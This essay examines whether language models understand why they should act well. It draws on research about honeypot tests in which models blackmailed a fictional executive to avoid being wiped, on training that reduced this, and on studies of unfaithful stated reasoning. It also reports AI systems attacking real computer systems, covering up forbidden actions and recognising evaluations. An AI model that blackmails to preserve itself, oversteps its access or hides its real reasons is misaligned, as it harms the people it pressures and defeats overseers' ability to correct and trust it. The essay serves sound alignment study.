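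Anthropic expects values to last better if Claude understands and endorses them, since merely imposed values can crack under pressure or be rationalised away. Socrates said something similar about true opinions, which run away until an explanation of why they are true ties them down. Anthropic has published some experiments on whether explanations have this effect on a language model.

### The blackmail tests

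Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, set out to correct a failure that Anthropic had named *agentic misalignment* the year before. In the best-known test, a model working through a fictional organisation's emails learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, *Teaching Claude why*. Other tests gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests *honeypots* because they tempt the model to misbehave.

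At least one of the models that resorted to blackmail recognised the moral problem but gave it far too little weight. In the transcript, the model writes that it is in an "ethical gray area" and that its plan could count as blackmail. It goes ahead because being wiped would stop it from serving American interests, the goal in its instructions.

Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all the models' training in good conduct used ordinary chats without tools such as email. In the tests, the model seems to have treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI often does.

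The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them. Both date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models. But their age was an advantage here, because Anthropic pretrained them before publishing the tests, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of the tests.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on near-copies of the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, collected responses to them and kept about 10,000 in which the model resisted the temptation. Training Sonnet 4 on these responses reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

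They then collected new responses with an extra instruction. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. The researchers deleted this instruction before training Sonnet 4 on the responses. The model resisted temptation in both sets, but it wrote more about its reasons in the new one. In a response from the original set, an AI that inspects damaged propellers takes only a sentence or two to reject sabotaging a rival system. In one from the new set, an AI that could falsify its performance data considers the dishonesty of doing so, grants that the measure is unfair and looks for a proper way to object. Training on the new set cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

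The most surprising result came from training on conversations in which the model gives advice. In these conversations, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The model helps the user think through their dilemma but takes no action itself.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
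| Resisting temptation in near-copies of the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users about their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid complains about a rule. Staff have to approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The engineer asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks what caused the accident that led to the rule, in which an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and whether anyone has fixed that cause. It also suggests letting the system take easily reversible steps at once and keeping human approval for the dangerous ones. This is good advice because it starts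 from what the rule is for.

A model trained on advice like this also wrote differently about Kyle. In a published transcript, it considered five options and rejected blackmail as manipulative, adding that a good goal doesn't justify every means. It decided to accept the wipe because the organisation's leaders had legitimately approved it.

The "reasoning" in these training sets is the explanation the model gives in its response. Kutasov and colleagues had switched off the hidden reasoning that many models do before answering. The training therefore taught Sonnet 4 to explain itself well, but whether those explanations produced its better conduct is a separate question.

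The results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the advice. Claude drafted each user's question and revised it. It then wrote an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Misbehaviour was 2% when Claude didn't revise the questions, which was within the margin of error, but 19% when it didn't rewrite the answers, hardly better than with no extra training.

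Outside the tests, the model trained on advice also did better overall than the models trained on near-copies, according to an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on near-copies, showed a similar pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

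### Documents, stories and a name

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching models the constitution itself. They had Claude write imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about it, along with stories in which an AI behaves admirably, and trained models on these documents before training them on any chats. Training on a large collection of the documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table because this experiment used a different starting model and only the blackmail test. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the advantage lasted through later reward training.

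The stories could show a character's reasons as well as its actions. About 12,000 of them depicted an AI that sets boundaries, handles its own mistakes calmly and stays composed in hard conversations. Adding these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although none was specifically about blackmail. The researchers don't know which part mattered, and they suspect that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

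A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of documents. Those that remembered the constitution better also answered open-ended questions about values better and blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalised it. But some of the models had trained on many more documents than others, and extra documents might improve memory and conduct separately. In that case, the correlation would be only weak evidence that one led to the other.

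Two other findings are less encouraging. In one honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when the researchers gave it another name, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Models trained on the documents also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and even Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

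A philosophy student can explain what Kant thought about lying without agreeing with him or, in Brandom's terms, keep score of Kant's commitments without taking them on. Similarly, part of what the models learned from the documents seems to be knowledge about a character called Claude, which they didn't always apply to questions about themselves.

### From wide generalisation to understanding

These results suggest an argument that the model has come to understand why it should act well:

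1. After training on advice to users, the model behaved much better in dilemmas of its own, which look very different.
2. A model that had only learned to repeat its training examples wouldn't have improved in such different cases.
3. So the model learned something that applies to both kinds of case.
4. What applies to both is the reasons for acting well, such as that a good goal doesn't excuse manipulating people.
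5. Applying reasons to new cases is a large part of understanding them.
6. So the model understands, at least in part, why it should act well.

The experiment supports the claim that the model improved, and it is hard to see how merely memorised advice about a power grid could have helped with Kyle. Hills would accept that applying reasons to new cases is a large part of understanding. The claim that the *reasons* are what carried over is open to doubt, because advice about a dilemma and good conduct in one have other things in common.

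The successful training sets may simply have been better written. When Claude rewrote the advice, it may have changed the recommendations, the tone and the level of detail as well as the reasons. The two sets of near-copies make a fairer comparison, because the model resists temptation in every response in both sets. But the instruction that produced more ethical reasoning also encouraged openness and deference to people, so the model may have behaved differently in other ways.

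A cleaner experiment would keep the recommendations and the quality of the writing the same, but swap the explanations between cases so that none fitted its case. The swapped set would contain just as much moral vocabulary. If a model trained on it improved as much as one trained on the original set, the reasons couldn't have caused the improvement. The comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why* don't isolate the reasons in this way.

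More varied training can also help, even without adding reasons. Kutasov and colleagues took a set of harmful requests used in reward training and added unnecessary tools and more elaborate instructions. The users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the honeypots. The effect was small, and variety can't easily explain why the final rewriting mattered so much. The advice covered the same range of dilemmas with or without the rewriting, yet misbehaviour was about 1% with it and 19% without it.

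### A learned character

The most serious rival explanation is that the training gave the model a character. Lazar suspects that later training brings out one of the many characters a model can imitate. If so, a few thousand pieces of thoughtful advice might bring out a conscientious character, who wouldn't blackmail people. This would explain why stories about calm, decent AIs reduced blackmail without discussing it. It would also explain why a change of name made Sonnet 4 behave worse. A doctor who knows why ibuprofen is dangerous doesn't start recommending it because someone calls her by the wrong name, so a change of name shouldn't have that effect on someone who understood the reasons.

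Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested the theory on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. They first trained it to be helpful without any safety training, and it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then wrote four constitutions. One based moral judgments on the consequences of acts, another on moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, and a third on virtues such as honesty and courage. The fourth required the AI to subordinate itself to human beings. For each constitution, another model revised answers to harmful requests until the answers complied with it.

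Some of the resulting models were trained on only 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half from a single category of harm, such as harassment. All of these models became much safer in general, and even the worst gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. They also tended to adopt the outlook behind their constitution. For example, a model trained on consequentialist answers about harassment or crime agreed more with statements typical of consequentialists than with statements about moral rules. The subordinate models matched their constitution's outlook less closely.

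This is a problem for the argument from generalisation. The consequentialist and the rule-follower disagree about why harassment is wrong, so at least one of them is mistaken. Yet training a model on either view affected it well beyond the topic of harassment and gave it a fairly coherent outlook. On Hills's account, nobody understands why something is wrong unless they have the right reason. So wide generalisation isn't enough for understanding, because a model can generalise just as widely from a wrong reason.

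The study gives weaker evidence about what the small models had learned. In the outlook test, the models judged whether a statement was "something you would say", which shows how they describe their role more than how they make decisions. The safety test consisted of harmful requests, so a general readiness to refuse would also have raised the score. In the blog post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critic grants that the theory itself predicts how easily a few examples can make a model helpful and harmless, but considers it an incomplete account of how AI systems behave.

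Having a character also doesn't rule out understanding. Suppose an actor who plays a doctor meets a series of real patients and, without a script, works out the right treatment for each. It would be odd to say he knows no medicine because he is only playing a part. If the character called Claude can work out what to do in new situations from the reasons that matter, the system that plays Claude has at least some grasp of those reasons. The change of name shows that Sonnet 4 didn't apply them consistently, but that test used Sonnet 4 without the additional training on reasons. Anthropic could repeat it on the model that learned from advice, and if the name no longer made a difference, the character theory would lose some of its support.

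### How far the improvement reaches

Anthropic's researchers differ somewhat in emphasis about how well such training carries over. Jack Lindsey, who studies what goes on inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and mentions that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes some of Claude's break-ins partly to motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into what it was already inclined to do. A model that can produce moral reasons fluently may be good at motivated reasoning.

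The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training often generalises poorly, since their near-copies did little good elsewhere, and they warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns reward. Their best result may also be slightly inflated. They compared many versions of their training sets by their honeypot scores, and the highest scorer among many usually owes something to luck. The advice doesn't resemble the honeypots, but those scores helped them choose it. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the advice also did well on the broader assessment.

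Teaching reasons may not be the only way to get wide improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods and used scores on safety benchmarks to improve them. The best methods also worked on a benchmark and on long test conversations that the agents hadn't used. Some of these methods may have taught reasons, but the agents were looking for higher scores.

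A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested without saying so. Neither finding concerns the experimental versions of Sonnet 4, which had never read about the blackmail test, but the scenario is lurid enough to arouse suspicion. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said its point was to produce results "visceral enough to land with people".

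### When the reasons favour a different act

The right response in all three honeypots is to leave the bait alone. A model that had learned never to do anything dramatic and to defer to management would score perfectly without understanding what is wrong with blackmail. The tests therefore can't be used to distinguish this model from one that refuses for good reasons.

The published transcript about Kyle suggests a better test. One option the model rejects is telling the organisation's leaders about his affair, for the good reason that the affair is gossip and has no legitimate connection with the decision to wipe the system. Suppose the emails revealed instead that Kyle had falsified a safety report to get the wipe approved. The leaders ought to know this because it bears directly on the decision, even though telling them might also save the AI. A model that had only learned to avoid intervening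 would say nothing, while a model guided by the reason it gave would report the falsified document through the proper channel and still accept the wipe if the leaders confirmed it.

The examiner could then change one more fact, so that the leaders already know about the report and have approved the wipe anyway. Telling them again would achieve little except delay. If a model reported Kyle in the first case but not in the second, its behaviour would depend on whether reporting him served a purpose. That would be better evidence of understanding than many more refusals to blackmail him.

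## Whether the stated reasons produce the behaviour

People often have one reason for doing something but do it for another. A doctor may know that paracetamol is safer than ibuprofen for a patient's kidneys, yet prescribe it because it comes first in the menu on her screen. Its place in the menu is then her operative reason. If a colleague asks why she chose paracetamol, she will probably mention the kidneys, and everything she says about them will be true. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. The reason also has to cause the action in the right way. It doesn't in Cullity's example of a driver whose reason for stopping an assassin makes him shake, and who runs the assassin over only because he is shaking.

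### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. His customers are served honestly, but Kant says we can't conclude that he acts from a principle of honesty, because a good reputation also helps his business. Kant was interested in whether such conduct has moral worth, but the case also raises a problem of evidence, since an honest shopkeeper and a shrewd one might charge the same prices and say the same things about fairness.

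Kant doubted that anyone could be certain of such a motive, even their own. But we could look at how the shopkeeper treats a customer he could overcharge without losing business, such as a tourist who doesn't know the local coins and is leaving on the next train. If he overcharges the tourist, honesty probably wasn't why his other prices were fair. If he doesn't, he may be honest, or he may suspect that the tourist is an inspector.

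An examiner can test a machine in the same way. Suppose the medical assistant advises against ibuprofen and says this is to protect the patient's kidneys. The examiner first changes the facts so that the kidneys no longer matter. Then she restores the danger but replaces the words "kidney disease" with blood results that imply it. If the advice stays the same after the first change but changes after the second, the assistant was probably responding to the words.

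Changing one fact at a time can mislead, though. If the patient also has a bleeding stomach ulcer, the ulcer alone is enough reason to avoid ibuprofen. The advice would then stay the same without the kidney disease, even if the assistant had properly considered both conditions. To test whether the kidney disease affects the advice, the examiner would first have to remove the ulcer from the case description.

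### What matters and what gets mentioned

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this kind of test into a measurement. In their opening example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

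To measure this more generally, the researchers have another model rewrite a question so that only one fact changes. They record how much the answers shift, measured by KL divergence, and how often the model's explanations imply that the fact mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across all the facts in the question. It is 1 if the explanations cite each fact in proportion to its influence.

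Here is how a bad medical assistant might do, with invented numbers:

| Fact in the question | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has kidney disease | 0.8 | 90% |
| The patient has days to live | 0.0 | 90% |
| The patient pleads for ibuprofen | 0.6 | 0% |

The correlation is about −0.28. The assistant's explanations would sound like a doctor's, but they emphasize life expectancy, which does not affect its advice, and omit the pleading, which does affect it.

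Matton and colleagues found cases where models answering real medical questions gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced them. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced.

### Hints that change the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might show why they answer as they do. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

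Five of the hints were in words. (The sixth just moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and it rarely worked.) In 41,832 runs, these five changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a recent DeepSeek model. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged |
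|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' explanations mentioned hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. This is a problem for a medical assistant, because social pressure is the more common of the two in conversations with patients, who often mention that a friend, perhaps a nurse, says ibuprofen is fine.

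Young took the six kinds of hint from a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's study, perhaps because the hints were more explicit or the judge was more lenient. Judging the same answers by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. So none of these percentages should be treated as a model's fixed level of honesty.

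Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. The model switched its answer in only 650 of the 5,976 runs with the reminder of an earlier answer. If it would have switched anyway in some of those runs, there was no influence from the hint to acknowledge, so the 35.5% may be too low.

A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though the answers may omit it only because they are short. In either case, someone who read only the answer would usually miss the reason behind it.

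### Reasons before and after the verdict

We can't learn much about models' moral reasons from experiments with hints about exam questions. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups. The models reasoned before choosing in one condition and explained their choice afterwards in the other. Another model sorted their reasons into eight consequentialist kinds, which appeal to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and eight deontological kinds, which appeal to principles such as treating everyone equally.

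The consequentialist share was 5 percentage points larger than the deontological share when the models gave their reasons first, and 23 points larger when they gave their verdict first. The verdicts also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how often they saved the larger group, the models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they didn't.

The models that chose before explaining saved the larger group less often, yet talked more about consequences in their explanations. These results can be reconciled, because the consequences could include a child's longer life or a doctor's future work. But we would also expect them if the models were explaining their choices in a way that made them look sensible afterwards. Reasons given before a choice also correlated more strongly with it than reasons given afterwards did, though Samway and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the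 earlier reasons caused the choices.

To establish whether a model's stated reasons produce its behaviour, researchers have to interfere with the reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it agrees with the answer and if inserting contrary reasoning changes the position the model goes on to take. *MoReBench* used a similar test on moral dilemmas. Replacing the thinking of three models with reasoning by human experts could change what the model chose to do, and the paper calls such reasoning moderately faithful.

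But the experts had argued for a particular action, so a model could have adopted their conclusion without weighing their reasons. A control that changed the reasons but kept the recommendations would show whether the model had weighed the reasons. Anthropic's training experiments also lacked this control.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons 13 models gave in six classic dilemmas with the choices they made. They used the stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for social rules, to universal principles. Reasons and choices mostly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models appealed to universal principles while choosing actions that the researchers thought fitted a lower stage, a mismatch they call moral decoupling.

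That mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and he thought people could defend either choice at any stage. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal the drug his dying wife needs, and there are high-minded arguments both for and against stealing it. A simpler and perhaps more telling result is that about 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people, and this barely changed from one dilemma to the next. If a model uses the same elevated language whatever it decides, we can learn very little from that language about why it decided as it did.

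### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare an explanation directly with what happened inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. Beckmann and Queloz explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that the first path puts the sum at about 92 and the second finds that it ends in 5, which together give 95.

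When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without explanations to imitate. If so, these are separate skills, and being able to explain arithmetic gives Claude no information about how it does arithmetic itself.

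Carrying the 1 does prove that the answer is 95, so Claude's explanation justifies the answer, but it doesn't describe how Claude reached it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a similar distinction about researchers' explanations of neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's own. The school method is only behaviourally faithful to Claude's addition, and only as long as Claude adds correctly.

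A patient may need only the justification, since it shows that the advice is good. The hospital also needs to know how the assistant reached the advice, because that determines how the assistant will advise the next patient.

The same research found a more worrying mismatch when Claude had to work out the cosine of a large number and the user suggested an answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion, inventing steps that would lead to it. But when it needed the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote down matched its internal computation.

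In a medical case, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs. Claude suggested asking about problems with her vision and gave pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. The question hadn't named pre-eclampsia, but the researchers found a representation of it inside the model. When they suppressed that representation, the model suggested asking about her appetite instead, which fits gallbladder disease. Here too, the stated reason seems to have been at least part of why Claude suggested asking about her vision.

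These are a few hand-picked cases. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that making sense of the results takes hours.

### From memorised answers to a principle

Beckmann and Queloz think that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it in language models:

1. *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. One Claude model had an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model said that it *was* the bridge.
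2. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and can keep track of them as they change. A small model that had seen only lists of moves in the board game Othello kept an internal record of the board. When researchers altered the record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.
3. *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that unifies them.

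The main example of the third tier is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 55 and 71, the sum is 126, so the answer is 13. A clock adds hours in the same way, but with 12 in place of 113.

The network first memorised its training examples, and it did badly on any others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right as well. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number $n$ as an angle on a circle and to add angles with a rule from trigonometry:

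$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,\qquad \theta_n=\frac{2\pi k n}{113}$$

Here $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is highest when $c$ is correct:

$$\sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

With only one circle and $k=1$, the correct answer 13 would score 1 and the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998, a gap too small to separate them reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of $k$, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

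The researchers had penalised large internal numbers during training, which worked against keeping a memorised table. They switched off different parts of the network at different times and found that the general method formed first. Accuracy on new examples rose sharply only later, as training removed the memorised answers. For a while the network contained the general method but didn't reliably use it, like the doctor who knows about kidneys but picks from the menu.

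Beckmann and Queloz describe large language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, some principled and some very shallow. For example, researchers have found a mechanism that correctly recognises valid arguments, but other mechanisms override it when the premises are implausible. A medical assistant could likewise contain a mechanism that represents why kidneys matter to a patient, and still take its answer from a partly memorised leaflet. Researchers would therefore need to show that the mechanism produced the answer, as well as that it exists.

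### Looking for a circuit for values

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) comes closest to such a discovery for values. It covers 14 fairly small models with public weights. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases, one better than the other, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. The difference was moral in some pairs and a matter of prudence, manners, taste or evidence in others. Five people checked the pairs and approved 227.

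In each model, Liga and colleagues had identified ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) as the ones that moved its moral answers. These heads mattered about as much for the other standards as for morality. Their share of the effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs about conduct when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. On 400 scenarios from a standard ethics test, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the model's verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

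The models have internal machinery that helps produce their verdicts, but they use the same machinery to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. The internal features that had looked specifically moral mostly responded to the word "morally". The models correctly named the kind of standard at stake 81% to 92% of the time, but removing this information from eight of them weakened the moral verdict by only a few per cent.

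Some psychologists think people also use the same machinery for every standard, so that alone is no objection. A greater limitation is that the study shows these heads help carry the verdict that one thing is better than another, but doesn't trace how a model gets from the reasons to that verdict. The circles in Nanda's network explain why the answer is 13. A similar finding for the kidney patient would be a circuit that combined kidney function, pain and life expectancy to give good advice in cases the model had never seen. Nobody seems to have found one. Perhaps nobody will, because addition follows a compact rule and weighing one good against another may not, in which case a good doctor wouldn't have such a circuit either.

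*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method: adding a pattern associated with a moral concern to a model's internal state and checking whether its behaviour shifts. Such experiments can show that the pattern can influence the model, but not whether it was producing the model's behaviour before the intervention.

### Reporting on internal states

Even if a model acts on the right reason, it may be unable to report that reason. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for a model's report about itself to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. And the model must have registered the state internally,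 which rules out cases where the state is only translated directly into words.

Lindsey tested this by adding the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

In another of these experiments, which is closer to the question of reasons, researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. Claude said it had been an accident. When they also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its claim about what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as an honest report should, but the claim was still false because the researchers had planted the concept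 there.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers asked an open model whether a concept had been injected. An injection raised the probability that it would answer "Yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%, though better prompts improved this a lot. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered hidden states without changing the visible text, and concludes that models process information about their own states before reporting on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, citing among other evidence a study by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. A model's ability to notice capital letters also doesn't show that it knows why it advised a dying patient to take ibuprofen.

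### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a similar weakness in people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

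Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their reasons from common assumptions about what makes someone like a thing. Outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to guess the same reasons that participants give, which supports this view. Song and colleagues' result is similar, because the speaker again seemed to know no more than an outsider would.

People can also misreport their moral reasons. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the moral opinions people had just given. Most participants accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many then argued for it.

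This does answer one argument against language models, that they lack understanding because they misreport their reasons. Nearly everyone misreports their reasons at times, even for things they understand. Huck Finn misdescribed why he protected Jim and still acted for a good reason. Similarly, Claude's false account of carrying the 1 doesn't prove that it can't add, and a medical assistant's inaccurate account of its reasoning wouldn't prove that it didn't understand the purpose of its advice.

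But the comparison can't count in a model's favour either. It only shows that people's stated reasons are weaker evidence than we tend to assume, so nurses and models alike have to show their understanding in new cases. It is also a little unfair to people. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people often get their reasons right when the real cause is a plausible one. Shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to find, but a nurse who refuses a patient ibuprofen has an obvious one. Beckmann and Queloz add that people can notice their own shortcuts, override them and look for a simpler principle, whereas a language model's mechanisms seem to lack such central control.

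In one respect, a model's reasons are easier to find out than a person's. Researchers could suppress Claude's representation of pre-eclampsia, ask it the same question again and see whether its response changed. They can't remove the thought of pre-eclampsia from a doctor's mind to find out what she would have asked without it.

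## Understanding a value and caring about it

A torturer may know as well as any nurse what pain is like and why people want it to stop. This suggests that someone can understand a value without caring about it. Some philosophers disagree. They think anyone who doesn't care about a value at all has failed to understand something about it. If they are right, an AI system that doesn't care about patients' health can't fully understand what medical advice is for, however well it answers questions.

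### Healing and poisoning

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates observes that whoever is best at preventing a disease is also best at causing one. He uses this against Polemarchus, who has been treating justice as a kind of skill at keeping money safe. Someone who is good at keeping money is also good at stealing it, so the just man turns out to be a thief. One way to avoid this absurd conclusion is to deny that justice is a craft, because people can use a craft for good or ill, but a just person doesn't steal even if he knows how.

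Aristotle explains in the *Metaphysics* why a craft can produce opposite results. Heat can only make things hot, but medicine can produce disease as well as health, because doctors work from an account of health, and they can learn from the same account what its absence is. For example, a doctor who knows what keeps blood flowing through the kidneys also knows how to stop it.

The two uses aren't quite equal for Aristotle, since the account is primarily of health and covers disease only as the lack of it. Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, concludes that a doctor who causes disease acts against the nature of medicine, even if the patient would be better off diseased. But the nature of medicine doesn't prevent the doctor from doing so. Baker thinks an Aristotelian politician would therefore want something like the Hippocratic Oath, which would be unnecessary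 if learning medicine were enough to make doctors heal their patients.

On Baker's reading, medicine also doesn't determine how far to pursue health, which is a question for a higher kind of knowledge concerned with happiness. Doctors don't prove that health is good either. People seem to learn that just by living a human life. Health here means the good condition of the body and doesn't include the patient's comfort. An assistant could therefore know all of medicine in this sense and still not know whether a little more kidney function is worth a painful last week.

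### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle calls the knowledge that would settle this *practical wisdom*, the ability to deliberate well about living a good life as a whole. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that erring on purpose is better than erring by accident in a craft, but worse in practical wisdom, since someone who deliberately ruins a friend's life shows no wisdom about how to live.

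Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from *cleverness*, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. A clever bad man may deliberate correctly and get what he wanted, which will be a great evil. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right goal. He thinks only a good person can see what that goal is, because wickedness distorts people's view of what is worth pursuing.

This is hard to believe of a successful con artist, who often sees clearly what his victims value. Aristotle could reply that the con artist sees only that they value their savings or their families, not that these things are worth protecting. But Aristotle also has a separate word, usually translated as "understanding", for judging soundly what other people say about practical matters. He says this involves only judging, whereas practical wisdom involves commanding what should be done. A con artist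 might have a good deal of understanding in this sense, and so might a language model that grades other people's moral arguments.

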